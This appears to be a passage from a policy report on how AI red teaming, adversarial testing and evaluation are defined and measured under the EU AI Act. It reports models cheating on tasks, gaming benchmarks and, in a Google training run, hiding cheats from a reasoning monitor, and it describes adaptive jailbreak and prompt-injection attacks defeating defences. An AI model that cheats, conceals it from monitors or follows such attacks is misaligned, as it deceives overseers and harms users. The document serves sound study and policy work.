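The denominator can change the figure even within one experiment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of hacking tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of the passes, but about 15% of all runs. Adding a stern warning against cheating to the instructions cut what the paper calls "cheat propensity" from 33.0% to 8.5%.

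A low score is also weak evidence about other settings. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model which cheats when little is at stake is a worry when more is. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that a model which rarely cheats on low-stakes tasks can be trusted with high-stakes ones.

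The cheating benchmark is an evaluation, not red teaming, because the scenarios are fixed, the tasks are ordinary, and nobody adapts an attack to the model. It could count as adversarial testing if Gray Swan chose the scenarios because they tempt agents to cheat. Gray Swan's benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons are clearer cases of adversarial testing, since they use jailbreaks.

Gray Swan does its red teaming in the Arena, a series of public contests that supplies attacks for its tests. One set of Arena figures covers 26 models and 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) broke a model at least once, but neither percentage is the chance that a criminal would succeed.

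The tracker's benchmarks also use different units. The score for chemical weapons is the chance of a break within one attempt. On indirect prompt injection, Faisal reports that attackers succeeded against an Nvidia model in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be 14.1 attempts. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, gives a more plausible version, a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks hijacks the model. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17%.

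### One percentage in a regulator's file

Suppose two companies each report an attack success rate of 1% to the EU's AI Office under the heading "adversarial testing". One means that 1% of single attempts worked, so a persistent attacker might well get through. The other means that attackers achieved 1% of their goals when allowed 100 attempts at each, so the chance per attempt could be as low as 0.01%. Both reports are accurate, but the models' success rates per attempt could differ by a factor of 100.

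The official needs to know how many attempts each goal got, what counted as success, where the requests came from, whether the attackers could adapt, and how often the judge was wrong about this particular model. For signatories of the Code of Practice, most of this information should already be in the Model Report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) already lists "static evals" for known risks and "adversarial auditing" under separate headings.

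Regulators should be wary of using attack success rates as a pass mark. Under a limit of 5%, the company that hired the best attackers and gave them a month would be the most likely to fail, while its rivals could pass by allowing one attempt per goal or using old jailbreaks. Until officials set a standard test protocol, a company's rate may reflect how thoroughly it tested rather than how safe its model is.

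### The same test over time

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that attack success rates can still be used to compare models. If a company sends the same 200 harmful requests to each new model, with ten tries per request and the same judge, many of the test's flaws stay constant. Suppose 36 requests (18%) get through on the March model and 12 (6%) on the June model. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the company has learned something useful even if neither percentage matches how often real attackers would succeed.

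Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions allow for this. Repeating the protocol ensures conceptual coherence, but the measurements must also have stayed equally accurate. The June model may phrase its refusals differently and confuse the judge, as Claude 2.1 did. It may also have learned the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

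The company can address both problems with fairly little work. It can have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model, and it can keep the March model and test it alongside the June model on new attacks that neither was trained on. If the June model also does better against the new attacks, the improvement is probably real.

A rise in the attack success rate is easier to interpret than a fall. If old jailbreaks start working again on a new model, and a check confirms that the judge scored the responses correctly, the new model is more vulnerable than the last one to attacks that anyone can copy. The developer doesn't need a perfect measurement to know that it should fix the model before release.

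## Attacks found in testing, reused as training data

A fall in the attack success rate is harder to interpret than a rise because developers often train a new model on the attacks that beat the old one. They work in a loop, which for the invented chatbot would go like this:

1. Ten testers attack the chatbot for two weeks. They find seven kinds of jailbreak and save the 300 messages that drew a harmful answer.
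2. Staff write the answer the model should have given to each message, usually a refusal. They may also have another language model write thousands of variations.
3. The developer trains the model on these messages and answers.
4. Testers attack the new version. If it fails too often, the developer trains it on the new failures and has it attacked again.

In this loop, a developer tests a chatbot, trains it on the attacks that succeeded, and tests it again. The loop combines red teaming, adversarial training and evaluation, and it is a sensible way to build a safer chatbot. How much the developer learns from the retest depends on where its attacks come from.

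### Rerunning the old attacks

The easiest retest is to send the 300 saved messages again, but a perfect score would be weak evidence because the model has already learned the right responses to them.

Chance can also flatter the new model. The testers saved these messages because they worked, but a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Say the developer reruns one message for each of the seven jailbreaks, and each message works 20% of the time. Even if the training had no effect at all, the chance that all seven would fail is

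0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

So the developer would have about a one in five chance of recording a perfect score for a model that is no safer. It could avoid this mistake by sending each message 20 times to both versions. The old model should comply about 28 times out of 140, so if the new one never does, the training has clearly changed something.

Rerunning an attack on a model trained on it is most useful when the attack still works, because that shows the training failed.

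### Holding attacks back

The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep some data out of training and test on it. For jailbreaks, a random split doesn't help much. If the developer trains on 240 of the 300 messages and tests on the other 60, nearly all of the 60 will resemble something in the training set, because the testers sent dozens of variations on each idea that worked.

A better method is to hold back whole attack families, meaning all the attacks that rely on the same trick. The developer could train on five of its seven jailbreaks and keep the ciphers and the slowly escalating conversations for the test. The results might look like this, with 100 attempts in each cell:

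| Attacks | Old model complies | New model complies | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages used in training | 35 | 0 | The model learned its examples |
| New messages using the same five tricks | 33 | 4 | It learned the tricks as well as the wording |
| Messages using the two held-back tricks | 34 | 19 | Some resistance carries over to other tricks |

The developer could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, 4% or 19% for the new model. The 19% is the best guide to how well the model would resist a trick it hasn't trained on, though two families are a small sample of the tricks people might invent.

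A family of attacks, such as ciphers, is no longer held out once the developer trains on it. It also loses that status, more slowly, if the developer tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that scores best on the ciphers, because the developer has then chosen the model partly for its resistance to them. In either case, the next test needs a new family of attacks.

Held-back families are also still attacks that somebody at the company knows. To find an eighth jailbreak, the developer needs fresh testers who have not spent two weeks with the old list. If they find three new jailbreaks, the developer will want to train on those too, but customers would then get a model that nobody has attacked. The last step before release therefore has to be a test. The developer could release the version the new testers attacked, with a filter to cover the three weaknesses, and test the filter first,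 or it could retrain the model and pay for another round of testing.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first large studies of red teaming for language models already connected attacks with training. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. They also trained some of the question-writing models by rewarding them when the classifier predicted an offensive reply, and they studied how varied the questions were. Variety matters if a developer wants to reuse the questions as training data. A program rewarded only for success can find one trick that works and repeat it with small changes, so a training set of 10,000 such questions might cover only one kind of attack.

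Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected 38,961 attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their stated aim was to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs, so they used "red teaming" for all three steps. This may be one reason later policy texts mix the terms.

They compared models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

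- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that writes several answers and returns the best one
- a model that had learned from people's ratings of its answers to be helpful and harmless

Of the model types that Ganguli and colleagues tested, only those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The team then released the attacks so that others could learn from them. Any developer can now use them for testing or training, so a good score on them means little unless the developer discloses whether it trained on them.

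Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of training on such attacks in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They had a language model continue stories and used a classifier to block continuations in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. The time contractors needed to find another missed injury then about doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool to help them and from 20 to 44 without it.

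The time contractors took to beat the classifier is a good measure here, because they had to find new failures. The training clearly helped, but a contractor could still beat the classifier in under an hour. Ordinary testing would not have shown either result. On stories that nobody had written as attacks, the classifier had cut injuries from 2.4% of continuations to about 0.003% before this training, and the training made no measurable difference.

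In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, a benchmark for automated red teaming, along with a method of training models to refuse harmful requests. The method used GCG attacks and kept updating them against the current version of the model, as in the inner step of the adversarial training formula. The trained model resisted GCG very well but did much worse when another language model rewrote the harmful request in ordinary prose. Mazeika and colleagues could see this weakness only because HarmBench includes many kinds of attack they had not used in training.

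### Attackers who adapt

The toughest published test of such training is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), in which a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed set of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

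Nasr and colleagues adjusted theirs. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result, used the score to pick the next attack and repeated this many times. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Three of the 12 defences relied on training the model on known attacks:

- **MetaSecAlign** protects AI agents from prompt injection. On the stored attacks in AgentDojo, the suite that xAI also used, the attack success rate was 2%. Against a program that adapted, it was 96%.
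- **Circuit Breakers** protects against jailbreaks. An adaptive program achieved 100% on HarmBench's harmful requests.
- **StruQ** also protects against prompt injection. The attack worked in every case the researchers tried.

The MetaSecAlign figures come from the same defence in the same test environment, so the attackers' ability to adapt explains most of the difference. A company that filed the 2% figure would be reporting its test accurately but badly misleading the reader.

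Defences of other types did little better. The attack success rate against two that rely on careful prompting rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71%.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a strong attack, not how much effort it would take to beat. Some of the defences may still stop people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and the researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

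They also think that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails against adaptive attackers, but that training that searches for new attacks as it goes can give real protection against the kinds of attack it searches for. HarmBench's results are consistent with this.

On some of the defences and tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, because the 100% combines the work of hundreds of people, but it still supports using human testers after an automated search has found nothing. Nasr and colleagues want these testers to be given details of every defence in the system. Fresh testers should therefore know the developer's safeguards well but not its list of attacks.

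Newer results are more encouraging about attacks that already exist. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns to adjust a few of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Its developers normally train it on three families of prompts: plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, and GCG strings. To test whether it needed all three, they trained separate versions on one family each.

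| Training data | Attacks rejected, on average | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |

The version trained only on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, did almost as well as the full version. This is good evidence that the defence had not merely memorised the attacks in its training data. However, the defence also makes the model refuse some harmless requests, with an over-refusal rate of about 10%.

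This result is consistent with the 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, because holding out a family of attacks tests whether a defence copes with other known tricks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and builds a trick for it. A defence can therefore do well on held-out families and still fail against an adaptive attacker. As of late 2026, a developer can reasonably hope that its training will carry over to some attacks it left out, but it has little reason to expect the training to hold against a skilled attacker unless such attackers have tried and failed.

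### When only the signal improves

Reusing attacks found in testing as training data has a subtler problem when a developer trains on the signal it uses to detect bad behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) report that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning as well as the answers.

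Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of the run:

- words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common
- the share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was becoming more honest.

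A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let h be the share of tasks on which the model cheats, and m the share of those cheats that it mentions. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch at most

h × m

The developer wants training to reduce h, but a penalty on what the monitor catches falls just as much if m goes down. Nothing in the penalty favours honest work over silent cheating, so the model may learn whichever is easier. In Google's run, m fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If h rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then h × m changed by a factor of

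1.26 × 0.636 / 0.888 ≈ 0.90

The monitor would have caught 10% fewer cheats even though the model cheated 26% more. For every 1,000 cheats at the start, there would have been 1,260 at the end, and silent cheats would have risen from 112 to about 459.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. The evidence is limited because Google analysed a small existing run, not a planned experiment, and the model never became part of a product. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

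Refusal training can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the same automated judge scores the chatbot's answers in training and in the retest. The chatbot might learn to open with an apology, which the judge counts as a refusal, and then give the harmful instructions. The score would be wrong even if the developer held back every attack from training and hired new testers. Nasr and colleagues warn that models can exploit weaknesses in automated judges, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A developer should therefore retest with a judge that wasn't used in training, or have people read a sample of the answers.

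### What the Code asks for

Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives as its example of a limitation training on bad behaviour that "makes identifying future instances of such behaviour more difficult". Google's accident closely matches this example. A signatory that released a model after such a run would have to explain in its Model Report why its monitors might now miss more cheating.

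Measure 7.5 supports the same conclusion. It requires the company to report changes that affect how well anyone can assess its mitigations, such as the model's reasoning becoming harder to read.

Measure 7.3, however, requires a description of the limits, not a measurement. On the least demanding reading, a company could comply by writing that "refusal training may not prevent every jailbreak". That sentence would be true of every chatbot on the market, so it would not help an official assess a particular one. No public record shows that a company has done this.

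Other parts of the Code make a thin answer harder to sustain:

- **Retesting.** If a company finds a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to add mitigations and then repeat its risk analysis before it goes ahead. It cannot simply train the model and assume that the problem is gone.
- **Keeping tests out of training.** The glossary suggests separating training data from test data, and respecting "canary strings", unique markers that test designers put in their files so that developers can filter them out. A random split of 300 similar messages would arguably count as separation. But evaluations must also be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, which is a good argument for holding back whole families.
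- **Protecting outsiders' attacks.** Under Measure 3.5, companies may not train on the test runs of independent evaluators after release unless the evaluators agree. An evaluator can therefore reuse its attacks on the next version and learn something from the result.

The rule on outsiders' attacks leaves a gap, which may be deliberate. A company is allowed to use an evaluator's results to reduce risk, so it could read about a new jailbreak, write its own examples of the same trick and train on those. Users benefit from the fix, but the evaluator's saved attacks become a weaker test, even though the company never trained on them.

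### One item for testing and training

Outside the Code, a company may have more room to blur the distinction between testing and training. Suppose two companies, one in Turin and one in Ghent, find the same seven jailbreaks. The Turin company trains its model on all seven, reruns them and records no successes. The Ghent company trains on five, finds that the two it held back succeed in 19% of attempts, and hires new testers, who find three more jailbreaks.

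Both then have to document their "adversarial testing and fine-tuning" as a single item, much as in Annex XI of the AI Act. Turin truthfully writes that it carried out extensive adversarial testing and fine-tuning, and that no attack known to the company now succeeds. Ghent reports the 19% and the three jailbreaks. Turin has shown only that its model resists the attacks it was trained on, and the model may well fall to the same three jailbreaks, but an official who compared the two files would probably think Turin's model was safer.

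If a text puts both activities under one heading, the official cannot tell whether testers failed to break a model or the company trained it to pass. The official would have to ask which attacks Turin had trained on and whether anyone had tried others since. The Code's separate headings partly solve this problem, although Turin could still list its rerun under evaluations.

There is a reasonable case for keeping testing and training together. A duty to test without a duty to fix would be worse than the current confusion of terms, because a company could record 300 harmful answers and release the model unchanged. On a literal reading, the Texas defence already protects a company that finds a violation by testing and doesn't fix it. Turin's users are at least protected from anyone who copies the seven jailbreaks, and Ziegler and colleagues' contractors took twice as long to beat a classifier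 trained on attacks they had found earlier.

Holding attacks back from training can also leave the model vulnerable to them. Ghent knows that ciphers work on its model and has deliberately not trained against them. If it released the model in that state to keep its test clean, its customers would bear the risk. Once Ghent has recorded the 19%, it should train on the ciphers too and find new attacks for the next test.

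Article 55 requires providers to identify systemic risks and to mitigate them, as separate steps, and Measure 4.2 requires them to look for risks again afterwards. Under those rules, Turin would find it harder to satisfy the AI Office, because after fixing seven problems it checked only for those seven.

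## How compliance guides and courses restate the rules

The staff who write such files in Turin and Ghent may never have read Article 55. A compliance officer can learn about it from a vendor's guide, a glossary or an exam course, which may word it differently. The examples here are selected, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

### Altered quotations

INNOQ's *Article 55*, a page in an online browser for the AI Act, adds "(red-teaming)" under the heading "Legal Text" and cuts the requirement that protocols and tools reflect the state of the art.

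INNOQ's cut matters more than its addition. A developer who relied on INNOQ's version would think that red teaming was required, but that any standardised protocol would do, however old. INNOQ's plain-language summary of the same article leaves out model evaluation.

DATUREX's *Art. 55 AI Act* also has a summary, labelled as AI-generated, above the official text. The summary's wording, "model evaluations including adversarial testing", is closer to the law than INNOQ's "Legal Text", and readers can tell from the label that the summary is not the law.

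Claru sells data for training and testing AI. Its *EU AI Act Red Teaming Requirements* quotes Article 55 as requiring providers to "perform adversarial testing, including through red teaming", but those words are not in the Act. The official text requires a model evaluation that includes adversarial testing. Claru's wording makes adversarial testing the whole duty and requires it to include red teaming.

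Suppose the invented chatbot's developer had a model large enough for Article 55 to apply and worked only from Claru's quotation. It would hire its ten testers for two weeks, write up the seven jailbreaks and conclude that it had complied. In one respect it would have done more than the article requires, since a good set of current attack prompts might have been enough. But it would not have measured whether the model can help someone break into a company's network, which a proper evaluation of systemic risks would probably cover.

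Claru also mixes testing with safety mitigations. On how large a testing programme should be, it correctly notes that the Act sets no minimum, then offers two yardsticks:

- **Anthropic's red teaming.** Claru writes that 183 people spent 3,000 hours on it and that the jailbreak rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. But Claru's own reference list credits the fall to "constitutional classifiers", which are filters on what goes into and comes out of a model. Testers can find failures, but it took the filters to block them.
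- **Claru's own annotation work.** Its teams have produced more than 241,000 safety labels. In the case study behind that number, they labelled outputs that had already passed a client's filters, to measure how often the filters failed. That is a useful evaluation, but the case study does not describe anyone attacking the system.

Claru also expects national authorities to fine companies that breach Article 55, although that power belongs to the Commission.

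None of these changes saved much space, since the clause on testing is only 34 words long. myctrl.tools' *Article 55.1(a)*, an entry in a catalogue of compliance controls, reproduces it word for word. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, shortens it on a slide to "model evaluation including adversarial testing", which still correctly presents adversarial testing as part of model evaluation.

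### Duties attached to the wrong systems

Aona AI, which sells software for managing companies' use of AI, writes in its glossary entry *What is AI Red Teaming?* (last updated in July 2026), "The EU AI Act mandates adversarial testing for high-risk AI systems." The Act instead mandates it for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Munich company with the CV-ranking tool would find no such duty in the rules for high-risk systems.

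Aona AI similarly misdescribes an American rule, writing that Biden's 2023 order "required red team evaluations" of powerful models before release. The order only made companies report on whatever red-team testing they had done. Aona AI updated its entry 18 months after Trump revoked the order but doesn't mention the revocation.

*The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, from the security testing company Synack, is more careful. It says high-risk systems "need adversarial testing to prove they can withstand real attacks". This overstates the law, because Article 15 requires a resilient system but doesn't specify how to check resilience. It is still sound advice for the Munich company, which can't know whether its tool resists hidden instructions until somebody tries some. Synack also acknowledges that the Act doesn't explain how to put these requirements into practice.

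Synack writes that the Act "names adversarial attacks explicitly" and then lists prompt injection, jailbreaking, data poisoning and model extraction. Article 15 names data poisoning but not prompt injection or jailbreaking, although both could fall under its wider phrase about inputs designed to make a model fail.

Two other glossaries change the term as well as the system. Ethyca's *Red Teaming (AI)* describes red teaming as "a required practice for foundation models" under the Act, so a small company with a modest language model might pay for an exercise that Article 55 doesn't require of it. Holistic AI's *Adversarial Testing* treats adversarial testing and red teaming as synonyms. It correctly calls them "a mode of evaluation", but a reader who applied the entry to Article 55 would conclude that a fixed set of attack prompts could never count as adversarial testing.

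The US Defense Department's lexicon on ai.mil more candidly calls AI red teaming an "evolving term" for any of several testing exercises. That definition is vague, but readers can at least tell from it that they should ask which exercise someone means.

HackerOne makes two other errors besides the one about "frequent red-teaming", which the Code of Practice requires for network and physical security. It describes such practices as "no longer optional", though the Code is voluntary. It also tells companies that by signing they "will be presumed to conform" with the Act, which the 2026 amendments contradict. A signatory that believed all this might hire HackerOne to attack its model, which would do no harm, and then assume that it had met its remaining obligations by signing.

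A compliance website's summary, *EU AI Act*, gives the duty for models with systemic risk as "Conduct model evaluations" and leaves out adversarial testing. This may be the most dangerous restatement because the omission is so easy to miss. A company that followed the summary could run only maths and coding benchmarks and breach Article 55 without realising it.

### Research papers that turn the Act into a checklist

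Researchers also restate the Act when they use it to grade other people's work. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) scored 35 studies of AI in transport against eight of the Act's requirements, on a scale from 1 (the study never mentions the requirement) to 5 (the study builds it in fully). The average for adversarial testing was 1.11, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If all the scores were whole numbers, these figures imply that 33 studies scored 1, one scored 2 and one scored 4.

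Conti and colleagues describe this requirement as carrying out "standardized adversarial testing protocols". Article 55 applies "standardised" to the protocols for model evaluation as a whole. Their reading is defensible, but a developer working from the checklist would probably choose a fixed list of prompts.

Conti and colleagues' change of scope is harder to defend. One of the 35 studies used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to forecast taxi demand. It got the lowest score for adversarial testing, but its researchers had no duty under Article 55. Conti and colleagues did leave out requirements that make sense only for commercial products, and their main finding, that researchers in this field pay little attention to security, holds whatever the law requires. The low scores support that finding, but they aren't evidence of a gap in what the paper calls "AI Act compliance".

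The checklist also has an item called "Real-world/pipeline attack testing", which cites Articles 9 and 60. The explanation under it covers preset metrics, plans for real-world trials and informed consent, but doesn't mention attacks. Only the explanation is right, since Article 60 deals with supervised trials of a system in ordinary conditions. A city that followed the label might hire hackers to attack its new traffic lights and still have no plan for the trial.

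Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) write as background in *AVISE* that recent regulations, including the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order, declare that "red teaming, or adversarial testing, is a necessity for AI systems". This merges the two terms, extends the duty to AI systems in general, and describes Biden's order as recent, although Trump had revoked it 15 months earlier. The paper presents a tool for automated security tests and none of its results depend on this sentence, but other researchers could still cite the paper as a source on the law.

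The table sorts these restatements by what would happen to a company that relied on them instead of the official text.

| Restatement | Main change | Compared with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Hogan Lovells, DATUREX | Shorter, with evaluation and adversarial testing in the right relation | Harmless shorthand |
| Aona AI | Adversarial testing for high-risk systems | Stricter |
| Synack | Adversarial testing as the required proof under Article 15 | Stricter, but good advice |
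| Ethyca, Holistic AI | Red teaming in place of adversarial testing | Stricter |
| Conti and colleagues, Lempinen and colleagues | Duties extended to systems that Article 55 doesn't cover | Stricter |
| *EU AI Act* | No adversarial testing | Looser |
| INNOQ | Red teaming added, state of the art removed | Both |
| Claru | Red teaming added, the rest of the evaluation removed | Both |
| HackerOne | A security exercise applied to models, and too much protection for signatories | Both |

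Synack and HackerOne sell security testing, so they gain if customers think the law requires more of it. That is a reason to check their claims against the official text. But the academics made similar mistakes without having a product to sell, and this selected set of examples can't show whether vendors exaggerate more than anyone else.

### What certificates teach

Professional certificates are supposed to teach people the rules more reliably. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs a well-known one, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions in three hours, and the association recommends at least 30 hours of study.

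The half-page outline in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) covers data for "training and testing" a model and "key activities to assess the AI system". It doesn't mention red teaming, adversarial training or model evaluation by name, but it leaves most details to the full syllabus. Gregory's *IAPP AIGP Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Study Guide* (2026), a commercial textbook for the exam, is 480 pages long. Its index lists one page for adversarial testing and has no entry for adversarial training.

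IAPP also publishes a glossary, which it tries to keep in line with the AIGP course. Its *101 AI governance key terms for 2025* argues that governance teams need a common understanding of terms to communicate clearly. Yet IAPP's *Key terms for AI governance* (2023, updated several times) has an entry for "adversarial attack" but none for adversarial testing or adversarial training.

An older edition of IAPP's *Key Terms for AI Governance*, from 2024, defines adversarial machine learning as a technique that "can be seen as an attack". NIST uses the same term for a field that includes defences such as adversarial training. A student who learned the IAPP definition might read that a developer used adversarial training and think somebody had attacked the model.

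The association does teach red teaming elsewhere. At its conference in September 2025, practitioners shared lessons from red-teaming more than 50 uses of AI. The programme, IAPP's *AI Governance Lessons from Red Teaming AI Use Cases* (2025), credits the practice with "ensuring that AI systems are developed and deployed responsibly", which red teaming can't do because it only finds problems.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a certificate in auditing AI (AAIA). ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists testing techniques for AI and ways to collect audit evidence, but the published outline uses none of the three terms. In the 12 questions of ISACA's *Free AAIA Practice Quiz*, "adversarial" appears only in references to generative adversarial networks, a method in which two networks train against each other to produce realistic data. Two other questions are about A/B tests,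 which evaluate a model by comparing two versions of it, without an adversary.

An auditor might understand "evaluation" as a review of a company's controls, the measures it uses to keep risks down. ISACA's outline for its certificate in AI risk lists evaluation as a part of managing controls. If an auditor asks for an evaluation in this sense, an engineer might send benchmark scores instead.

RooCloud's *ISACA AAIA Certification Prep*, an independent course for the audit exam, teaches "Prompt Hardening & Adversarial Testing" together as controls for AI threats. Prompt hardening changes a system's instructions to make it harder to attack, so the course groups a mitigation with a test, much as Annex XI does. Auditors can separate the two by distinguishing controls that prevent a problem from controls that detect one, a distinction the course covers seven episodes later.

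Suppose a bank in Lisbon wants to buy the invented chatbot, and its compliance officer asks for proof of adversarial testing. The developer sends a file of 10,000 attack prompts with the refusals it trained the model to give. The file documents adversarial training and contains no test results, but an officer who knew only the public outline of the AIGP exam would have no reason to object to it.

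An ISACA-trained auditor might do better, even without knowing the term, because the syllabus covers evidence and sampling. The auditor would probably ask when the developer collected the evidence and which version of the chatbot it describes. These questions could easily lead the auditor to request the right evidence, a log of attacks run after the last round of training on the version the bank will use.

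### AI literacy under Article 4

Far more people will receive AI literacy training than will take these exams, because Article 4 of the Act applies to companies that provide AI systems or use them at work. Until July 2026, those companies had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, now requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level. Legislators thought the old duty was too heavy, particularly for smaller companies.

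Neither the new article nor the recital that explains it mentions testing. On the least demanding reading, a bank could comply by showing all staff a short video about chatbots. But the measures must reflect what staff already know and where they will use AI, so a regulator could argue that the officer in Lisbon, who reads developers' test reports, needs more than the video.

The official material is unlikely to fill the gap alone. The recital suggests drawing on a digital skills framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Those are reasonable starting points for the general public, but neither seems a natural place to explain an attack success rate. The Commission must also publish practical examples, which could include how to read a safety report.

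Synack rightly points out that such training has limits. It can show that staff understand AI, but a company can't use its staff's AI literacy as evidence that its system resists attacks.

### AI assistants as guides to the Act

Compliance staff can also ask an AI assistant. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the Act between May and August 2026. Five were specialised products or research systems, and three were general models with search or retrieval tools. In the easier version of the test, the assistants each answered between 62.7% and 90.3% of the questions fully correctly. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently beat the general ones overall.

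None of the questions the assistants failed most often was about adversarial testing, so the scores provide little evidence of whether an assistant would repeat Claru's version of Article 55. The test did reveal a similar problem with the phrase "limited risk". Many guides, as well as Conti and colleagues, list it as one of the Act's risk categories, but the Act doesn't define it. An assistant that used the phrase was supposed to point this out, and the answers failed in 33 of 48 gradings.

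Another question was what "testing data" means and why it must not leak into training. Article 3 of the Act defines the term, but 10 of 16 answers didn't cite it. One assistant cited five other provisions instead. A compliance officer who followed those references would find duties to test but no explanation of what makes test data different.

The graders sometimes preferred a simpler answer than the law supports. One question asked whether an AI system that only structures information or removes duplicates is high-risk when companies use it in a sensitive area such as recruitment. The expected answer was a clear no, and graders failed assistants that answered "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. Under Article 6, such a system is still high-risk if it profiles people, so the assistants had reason to hedge.

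## Proposals for clearer wording

Vendors and course writers would make fewer mistakes if laws defined their testing terms. Researchers and governments have suggested several ways to make testing duties more precise, some of which would close gaps in the laws and codes described above.

### Questions to settle before a test

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six published exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON competition. They found that the exercises had little in common. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to attack next. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but red teaming of two of the models continued for six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it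 was easy to produce.

Every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led the developer to withhold the model, but companies mostly publish reports about models they have released, so an exercise that led a developer to withhold a model would probably not appear in this sample.

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers. In 20, people attacked models by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI, for instance to write prompts. In another 14, a program kept altering a prompt until it exposed a problem, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as a step in training. Some of this variety arises because the researchers searched for papers on jailbreaks as well as red teaming. They conclude that red teaming is useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

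One proposal is a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Several of the questions cover points that existing policy texts leave out.

| Question, in short | Where it was left open |
|---|---|
| Which version will the team attack, and with what safeguards? | Biden's 2023 order, Annex XI of the AI Act |
| What level of risk is acceptable? | Article 55 |
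| Who are the testers, and what time and access do they have? | The American definition, xAI's card for Grok 4.20 |
| Who must fix the problems, and how will anyone check the fix? | The Texas defence |

If a law required answers to these questions, a company could still reply that two interns would attack the model for an afternoon, but it would have to put that in writing, and an official could object. Feffer and colleagues also ask how a company will check its fixes, but not whether it trained the model on the attacks it uses for the check, so the Turin company could answer that it would rerun its seven jailbreaks.

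### Testing with and without safeguards

In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. CSET observes in its report (2025) that people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Feffer and colleagues had noticed the same thing in early work, some of which testers called red teaming although it was mainly an exploration of what a model could do.

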